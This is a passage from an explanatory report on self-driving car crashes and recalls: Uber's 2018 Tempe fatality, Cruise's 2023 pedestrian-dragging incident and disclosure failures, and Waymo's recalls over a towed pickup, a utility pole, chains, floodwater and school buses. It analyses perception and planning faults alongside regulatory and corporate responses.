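The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors. Blood tests had found a high level of methamphetamine, and Arizona law required her to give way to vehicles.

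The report lists the software's mistakes in its findings, not in that statement, and describes them as limitations whose risk Uber should have managed. The reasoning is that a system under development is expected to fail, so safety depends on the safeguards that catch its failures.

Uber had removed much of that protection. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in each test car and noted unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver too, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the video. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan.

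In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that dozens of uneventful trips round the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised this and still put the driver first among the causes. The NTSB's own analysis partly supports him, since it describes humans as very poor at watching an automated system for failures. But streaming a show for the whole trip goes well beyond drifting attention. The driver's inattention explains why nobody stepped in that night, but the car had nothing else to fall back on because of Uber's decisions, which also applied to its other test cars.

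The NTSB does not decide legal liability. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each part of the software involved:

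- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and uses them in the forecast.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if that will only soften the impact. Braking can also build up four times as quickly.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority.

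Uber also put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

Uber then replayed the crash using software from September 2018. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers already knew in detail. Uber also said that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to check a hazard before it must brake.

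### Whether other developers keep the history

Uber's statement about keeping an object's history is unusually explicit. Other developers describe related safeguards that would have helped in Tempe, but they do not make clear what happens to an object's track when its label changes.

Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, says its system tracks moving objects it cannot categorise. In its example, a box falls off the back of a truck. The software labels the box a generic object and estimates its current and future position, and the vehicle stops. Uber's 2018 system would have treated an unknown object as stationary. A developer could adopt Aurora's approach and still discard an object's tracking history when the software reclassifies it from a generic object to a pedestrian, so preserving that history requires a separate safeguard.

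Zoox runs a collision-avoidance system in parallel with its main software. Its job notice *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* says the system uses raw sensor data to look for obstacles along the car's intended path, partly with geometric methods. Such a check could detect a solid object moving into the lane even while the main software was switching between labels. *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), a Zoox patent application, describes a secondary system that avoids a collision when the primary one has a problem. The application shows that Zoox has considered this design, but its cars may work differently.

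Waymo's current network uses learned descriptions of objects, so it depends less on a single label. In principle, it can keep an object's history when the label changes, but the design does not guarantee this. Tracking can also fail for other reasons. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi lost continuous track of a pedestrian two seconds before it hit her, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

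## The pedestrian thrown into a robotaxi's path in San Francisco, 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan struck a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco, throwing her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi that had nobody on board and lost track of her. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for a twentieth of a second, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

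Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports after redacting parts of Exponent's. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on its data, so Exponent's judgements need more caution than its timings. Koopman (2024), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same documents in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* to argue that the company could have prevented much of the harm, and he makes the case at greater length in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

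### From the green light to the impact

The robotaxi had waited at a red light in the right-hand lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The woman walked onto the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
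| 7.9 before | 5.5 | She steps into the robotaxi's lane |
| 5.3 before | 13.5 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| 4.7 before | 15.0 | She stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 1.17 before | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
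| 0.25 before | 19.1 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 after | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 after | 0 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 after | 0 | It stops again, with its left rear tyre on her legs |

The robotaxi's perception worked well until the Nissan hit her. The software detected her 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, correctly labelled her as a pedestrian and tracked her along the pavement and into the road.

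The weakness was in prediction and planning. The software forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan and compared each with the robotaxi's route, but it did not compare the two paths with each other. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the forecasts were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but Exponent found that the software did not account for that possibility.

### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

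Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would not have touched the pedestrian if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system that reacted only to people in its own lane would have had to respond instantly. Cruise's software took about half a second, and the brakes had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it reached her.

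A human driver in the robotaxi's place would have had about 2.1 seconds to notice the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and start braking. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and it concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her. The figures support this, although the quickest drivers might have barely avoided her.

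A delay of 2.1 seconds is a long time for software. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation. Cruise went further in January 2024 and said that its car "unavoidably struck her". That is true only of a car that does not respond to a collision in the next lane. A car that braked whenever two other road users' forecast paths crossed would often brake unnecessarily, because drivers usually stop in time. An actual collision a few feet away is much rarer and is a clear reason to brake.

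Koopman also objects that the robotaxi had earlier sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking across its lane. It did so because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She did clear the lane in time, but the car kept accelerating after she had stopped in the next lane with traffic on both sides of her. Koopman argues that this was apparently inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The rule also allows other action that keeps the pedestrian safe, so the legal point is open to dispute.

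His practical point is stronger. The recorded speeds suggest that if the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, twice the actual distance. It could then have stopped in time, even with the same half-second delay.

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a person stranded between lanes of moving traffic is a familiar hazard, and a car can slow down for her without predicting how she might end up in its path.

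Part of the response did work. By the end, the software no longer had a reliable label for the woman, but it detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible person and braked hard. This rule was more cautious than Uber's in 2018.

### How a frontal collision became a side impact

After the Nissan hit her, the woman tumbled over its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds. Within the first second, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. It recognised her only intermittently after that, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's detailed analysis of this period, but the software probably lost track of her because someone tumbling over a car neither looks nor moves like a person walking.

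Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the front of the robotaxi that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors used in collision detection. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view.

The software then went through four steps:

1. The collision detection system registered that the car had hit something.
2. To work out where, it looked up the most recent tracked positions of nearby objects. The track it used did not match the woman's real position and put her beside the car instead of in front of it.
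3. It therefore classed the collision as a side impact, which Cruise's rules treated as less severe. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but this one triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.
4. The software checked whether the car was already in a suitable place. It was in the outermost lane, next to a cycle lane, but the stored map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software rejected the spot and moved the car.

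Losing the pedestrian label made no difference at this stage, because the collision rules treated every object as a possible pedestrian unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large. The error in the pedestrian's position mattered instead. The label had mattered far more in the Tempe crash.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. Judging by its account, a correct map would probably have kept the car where it was despite the mistake about the impact.

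### Why the car kept moving

The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph as it dragged the woman. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. According to Koopman, Cruise had apparently not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

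Her body was also holding the car back. About two seconds after the car moved off, its left front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, the software detected a mismatch between the wheels' rotations, treated it as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. It never recognized that someone was underneath. Without the fault, the robotaxi could have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

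Cruise had designed the pull-over to take a car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. With a clear road ahead and the victim supposedly off to one side, pulling over was sensible. But the software had no representation of a person beneath the car, so its plan did not account for her. The design also had a more general weakness because the fallback began immediately after a collision, when the sensors had just lost track of the victim, yet relied on her last detected position.

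Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Its comparison with human drivers therefore favours Cruise on the first impact but counts against it on the dragging.

Koopman proposes keeping the car still after such a collision until remote assistance staff have checked the scene. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not verify this. A short wait would have left the car blocking a lane. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have led Cruise to favour moving at once, but the published documents do not confirm this.

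Cruise's car could have stayed still without any sensor on its underside, because it had a camera image of the woman's legs and a record of her being hit seconds earlier. Waymo's robotaxi, by contrast, had no view of the cat Kit Kat once he was underneath it.

### What the recall covered

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

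The hit-and-run was rare, but the same faulty pull-over could have followed any collision in which the software misjudged the position of a person near the bumper. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise submitted the report on 2 November, though NHTSA dates it 7 November. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and companies usually fix a robotaxi's defect with a software update. According to NHTSA, the defective software may wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars remotely and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

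The recall covered what a car does after a collision, but not the acceleration towards the crosswalk or the failure to consider a crash in the next lane. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The agency had received two crash reports involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

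### What Cruise left out

Cruise employees' failure to disclose the dragging did not contribute to the woman's injuries. At 3:45 am on 3 October, an engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with her underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials later that day.

For the briefings, Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". The engineer's internet connection kept interrupting the video in the meeting with NHTSA, and probably also in the one with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at either meeting. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the video without interruption that afternoon and asked about it.

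Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but the DMV did not receive it until 13 October. According to CalMatters (2023), the DMV had learned of the second movement from NHTSA.

NHTSA found that two of Cruise's crash reports left out the dragging, an omission that connection problems cannot explain. Quinn Emanuel attributed it to a paralegal working with little oversight, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* cites messages in which Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a draft that left out the dragging.

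Cruise also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, and kept saying so on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior communications staff had learned otherwise. The video it showed reporters ended before the car dragged her. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Their complaint about those stories was legitimate, but Cruise's own account was also incomplete.

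Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise would probably not have given NHTSA the full video if it wanted to hide the dragging. However, the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Cruise considerably weakened the firm's conclusion in November 2024, when it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

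### The suspension and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The California DMV suspended Cruise's two driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service, on 24 October 2023. The suspension took effect immediately and with no set end date, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, but it paused all its driving across the country.

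The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the testing permit. It said that the car's behaviour raised concerns about whether Cruise's driverless vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's omission had hindered its oversight. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman suspects that the DMV was reacting mainly to having been misled. Even with full disclosure, though, the DMV would have had grounds to act on its safety concerns.

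Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees in December 2023, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman.

On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise, solely for the incomplete crash reports. Under the same agreement, Cruise had to report regularly on its operations and meet the regulator every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

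General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi programme and concentrate on driver assistance for its own cars. It cited growing competition in the robotaxi market and the time and money needed to expand the service.

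## Objects detected but misjudged: a truck towed backwards, a pole, chains and floodwater

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software lost track of a person's movement or position in the critical seconds. Four of the recalls that Waymo filed between February 2024 and May 2026 concern robotaxis that drove into things that mostly stayed in plain view: a pickup truck, a pole, chains and gates, and floodwater. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

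The dates and numbers below come from Waymo's recall filings.

| What the cars met | When | Collisions | Recall filed | Cars covered | When every car had the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup on tow, backwards and at an angle | 11 December 2023 | 2 | February 2024 | 444 | 12 January 2024 |
| Utility pole in an alley | 21 May 2024 | 1 | June 2024 | 672 | 6 June 2024 |
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | December 2022 to December 2024 | 16 | May 2025 | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 |
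| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | None, but the car entered the water | May 2026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 (interim limits only) |

Each recall count includes every car that used the affected software, whether or not it crashed. In the first three cases, Waymo updated every car before filing the recall. It filed the flooded-road recall while still developing the final remedy.

### A pickup facing the wrong way

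On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was improperly driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. Waymo described the collision in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

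The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. The impacts were light because all the vehicles were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds. Neither robotaxi had riders, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

If the tow truck had lifted the pickup by its tail, the pickup would face backwards and roll on its front wheels. Waymo told NHTSA that the pickup's rearmost axle had a significant steering angle. On a pickup travelling backwards, that is the front axle, which steers. If its wheels are turned 20 degrees from the body, the pickup can follow the tow truck in a straight line only with its body at 20 degrees to the road, so that the wheels point straight ahead. With 3.5 metres between the hitch and those wheels, the nose would be about 1.2 metres to the side.

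The pickup was therefore moving north while facing roughly south, slanted so that its nose was in the right-hand lane and its tail in the turn lane. Ordinary vehicles move along the line of their own body, either forwards or in reverse, and a prediction model learns this from nearly every vehicle in its data. A model that assumed the same of this pickup would predict that it was backing out of the right-hand lane. At 25 mph, it would move sideways at almost 4 metres a second and clear the lane within about half a second. In fact the pickup kept going straight, with its nose still in the lane.

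Treating the pickup as a trailer leads to much the same mistake, because a trailer that swings out normally comes back into line. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles but has not published the path its software predicted. Either explanation would fit that description, because the software may have kept predicting a correction that did not happen.

The robotaxi detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion. A few seconds of tracking would have shown that the pickup was holding its position across the lane, and simply projecting that motion forward would have predicted its path correctly. The same method would have worked for Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In both crashes, the software seems to have given more weight to an assumption about how a type of object moves than to the measured motion.

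Waymo started installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. It has said that the update addresses the wrong forecast, but has not explained how the new version handles a vehicle that faces one way and moves another. The company's safety board decided to file Waymo's first recall in February, after several discussions with NHTSA.

### Two cars, one error

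All 444 recalled cars could make the same mistake because they ran the same faulty software. Suppose, by contrast, that one human driver in 50 would misjudge the pickup and hit it. If drivers err independently, the chance that two in a row hit it is one in 2,500. But if one robotaxi hits it, a second with the same software that approaches in a similar way probably will too. A fleet could therefore have the same average crash rate as human drivers and still have its crashes in clusters.

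Because both collisions involved the same tow truck, the second is weak evidence about how often robotaxis met such vehicles. It does make it much less likely that a temporary fault in the first car, such as a dirty sensor, explains the first collision.

Waymo told NHTSA that a robotaxi was exceptionally unlikely to encounter vehicles in this configuration. That may well be true, but one such tow truck can pass many robotaxis in an afternoon. Nothing in Waymo's accounts suggests that the first collision changed how the second car drove a few minutes later. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn separately, because one correction reaches every car.

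The correction did not cover every towed object. On 13 May 2024, an observer in Phoenix saw a Waymo repeatedly leave its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists the incident. The following month, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how its system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as something on a trailer. A tree poses a different problem from the pickup because the software may identify it correctly but still be unable to predict its path sensibly, since trees do not normally move from place to place.

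In 2021, Tesla owners recorded two related errors in the company's driver-assistance software. In one video, the car mistook a low yellow moon for an amber traffic light. In the other, the car was following a truck loaded with unlit traffic signals, and its display kept drawing them as signals on the road ahead. The moon looks about as wide as a 30-centimetre signal lens 33 metres away, so software can't tell them apart by size in a single camera image. It can tell them apart as the car moves, because a real signal appears to grow as the car approaches and the moon does not. The signals on the truck are harder to rule out, because the software correctly identified them as traffic signals but didn't recognise them as cargo. The two videos don't show how common such errors were, and they are poor evidence about Tesla's software in 2025 and 2026, when the company was using a single end-to-end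 network.

### A pole with a low damage score

At 11:47 am on 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley, according to the report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car was on its way to collect a passenger and was pulling over at 8 mph. A car braking moderately from that speed stops in less than two metres.

The alley had poles along both sides, at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*).

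Waymo's perception system had detected the pole but given it a "low damage score", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo did not define the term there, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A self-driving car needs such an estimate so that it does not brake hard for every plastic bag or twig, but Waymo's system scored a utility pole too low.

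A low score was not enough to cause a crash. Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the stored map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
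4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Most utility poles stand behind a kerb. If the map includes the kerb, the car stays on the road side of it, however the software scores the pole. Waymo's software could therefore have scored many poles too low without a car hitting any of them, so the scoring error could have been common even though the crash was rare.

The Safe Autonomy blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably drive down the centre of the alley without trouble, and notes that the crash happened during a pullover. A developer who tested only the drive through the alley would probably have missed the fault. Pulling over is routine for a robotaxi, which does it for almost every passenger.

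The car detected the pole but misjudged it, and this perception error was the main failure. It would have been harmless if the map had included the road edge. Waymo described the problem to Gizmodo as "a mapping and software issue". Between 29 May and 3 June, it installed software that responds better to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added the missing road edges to its maps, and all 672 cars were using the new maps by 6 June.

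The map edge keeps the car away from a pole even if the score is still wrong, and the better software helps with a pole the map has missed. However, the recall covers only poles and pole-like objects. Waymo did not disclose whether its software had also underrated other solid objects, such as a boulder or a concrete block.

### Chains and gates

NHTSA had opened an investigation eight days before the pole crash. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 reports about Waymo's robotaxis, including 17 crashes. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. The agency soon added nine more reports, including one about the pole crash. In its letter to Waymo of 23 May, NHTSA objected that several of the cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

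Seven of the collisions on NHTSA's list involved chains or gates. Waymo then told the agency about nine more collisions with this type of barrier, for a total of 16 in two years, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

A chain that is obvious to a person can be nearly invisible to lidar. A lidar scans in rows, and the gaps between the rows widen with distance. If the rows are 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps are about 10 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres and 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres. A chain 2 centimetres thick, stretched level across a driveway, can lie entirely between two rows. A thin upright post is easier to detect because it crosses many rows. Most chains sag, so a few pulses usually hit them, but these produce only scattered, weak returns with empty space above and below.

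Engineers have good reason to make software ignore returns like these, because rain, exhaust fumes and loose twigs also produce them. Most pulses pass through a gate with widely spaced bars and reflect off the road behind it, so the way ahead looks open. Cameras can pick out a chain more easily, but it appears as a thin line that may resemble a shadow, a crack or an overhead cable. After detecting the line, the software still has to treat it as something solid that blocks the whole width of the road.

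If a map was made while a gate was open, it shows a through road, and the car has to rely on its sensors over the map when the gate is later shut. In June 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo how it limited the effect of traffic control devices that had moved since it mapped an area. NHTSA counted gates and chains among those devices where they control traffic on private property. A person would take a chain across an entrance to mean that the way is closed, even without being sure that it could stop a car.

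Waymo said the collisions happened because of how its system detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. The company did not say how many of the 16 collisions had each cause, so it is unclear whether the system had more trouble sensing thin objects or treating them as solid.

Waymo's remedy was a software release, which it began installing on 7 November 2024 and had in every car by 26 December. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last collision in the count happened on 11 December, during the rollout, so the car could have had either the old or the new software.

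Waymo told NHTSA that it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. But almost two years passed between the first listed collision and the November release, while the update for the pickup problem took nine days. Either the barrier problem was much harder to fix, or Waymo considered it less urgent because nobody had been injured.

The recall covered only 1,212 vehicles, although Carrier Management (2025) reports that Waymo had more than 1,500 on the road by then. The recall applied to software older than the November release, and cars that joined the fleet later would not have used the older software.

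NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action. It cited the pole and barrier recalls and its own data analysis, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* states that the agency had by then collected 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Those totals cover every type of behaviour under investigation, so the injury does not contradict Waymo's statement that no one was hurt in the 16 barrier collisions.

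### Why water depth is hard to measure

On a flooded road, a car can safely drive through shallow water but may float in deep water that looks the same.

Lidar is poorly suited to telling shallow water from deep water. From a sensor 2 metres above the ground, a pulse reaches water 30 metres ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees to the surface. At that angle, still water reflects about two-thirds of the light away from the car. The lidar then registers a gap, or false points from whatever the reflected light hits next. The rest of the light enters the water, where mud scatters or absorbs most of it before it can reach the road and return. Radar also reflects off the surface. A camera records ripples, colour and reflections, but muddy water hides the road whether the water is 5 or 50 centimetres deep.

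A car could estimate the depth of floodwater by comparing the water's edge with the road heights in its map. If the lowest point of the road is 60 centimetres below the waterline, the water there should be 60 centimetres deep. This method needs accurate height data and assumes that the flood has not washed the road away. It also does not measure the current.

Small errors in estimating the water's depth matter a lot. A car 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide displaces almost 900 kilograms more water for every 10 centimetres the water rises above its floor. If no water leaked in, a 2.2-tonne car of that size would start to float once the water was about 25 centimetres above its floor. Its tyres would lose grip before that, and a current could then push it sideways.

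### The car that slowed but did not stop

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross but "proceeded at reduced speed". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the flood swept the car into a creek.

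The car's perception system detected the water and identified it as possibly impassable, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped.

Waymo left the cause blank on the recall form, but it limited the defect to "higher speed roadways". One plausible explanation is that the planning software may have required stronger evidence before stopping in a fast lane, because stopping there is dangerous. Two other Waymo recalls describe similar trade-offs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed some of its cars' entries into freeway construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" in July 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it said that cars might set off again near a stopped school bus to avoid being in its way. These recalls do not establish what happened in San Antonio, but they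 make it more plausible that the software put a rule against obstructing traffic ahead of caution.

Slowing down helped Google's car with the duck in Mountain View because the scene became clearer as the car observed it for longer. Muddy water, however, does not become much easier to judge as a car gets closer. If the car slows down but still can't judge the water and never stops, it enters the water at a lower speed. With moderate braking, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 40 metres to stop, and remote assistance staff could then look at the road through its cameras.

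### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain, much as Avride had done when it excluded the streets around the ducks in Austin. The restrictions did not change what a car would do if it came to a flooded road anyway.

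The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of Waymo's driving system. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied the remedy, and required the company to describe one in an amended report. The Washington Times (2026) reported that service in San Antonio stopped for weeks, Waymo's longest shutdown up to then.

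The restrictions proved weak on 20 May, when more than two inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers could take effect. The explanation is credible, but it shows that a restriction that depends on a warning may come too late in a flash flood, leaving only the car's own response to the water to protect it.

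Waymo later said that only one vehicle in Atlanta had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been "temporarily waylaid", according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, said her robotaxi got stuck three times, so a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville.

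Heavy rain stranded Waymo cars again on 18 November 2026, this time in San Francisco. One blocked traffic at a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, and another sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that a third stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, when cars were already stuck.

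According to Waymo's filing, the company had responded to the San Antonio incident only by restricting its operations and changing its maps when the Atlanta incident happened. These interim limits therefore failed in Atlanta before Waymo had finished a repair. The filing contradicts Engadget, which describes the response as a software update that failed to prevent the Atlanta incident.

The San Francisco incidents are harder to interpret. If the cars stopped because their software judged the water too deep, they made a safer choice than the car in San Antonio, though they blocked the street. But at least one had stopped on a flooded crosswalk, with water already around it. To avoid a flooded road, a car has to stop before it reaches the water, while it can still turn round.

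## Stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, more than 20 times between August 2025 and March 2026, although American school buses are large, yellow and much easier to recognise than a thin chain or deep water. Google was already demonstrating in 2015 that its software could identify one. Waymo said in January 2026 that none of the incidents up to then had involved a collision.

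### What the signals change

Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, according to FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses*. Drivers must wait until the bus moves off, the lights go out or the bus driver waves them on. Drivers on the far side of a median may keep going. A self-driving car therefore has to identify the bus, detect whether its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and determine whether a median separates them. Even if it identifies the bus correctly, it may break the law if it gets either of the other two wrong.

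The signals can be hard to see. Stop arms swing out from the driver's side, so the bus hides them from a car arriving on its right. A flashing lamp that is lit half the time looks dark in half of all camera images, so the software has to compare images over a second or so. The signals may also come on when a car is already close. A car braking moderately from 35 mph needs about 31 metres to stop, so if the arm starts to move when the car is 20 metres away, the car has to brake about one and a half times as hard.

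### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. The local station WXIA-TV aired video of the incident that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

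NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of only this one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that there had been others.

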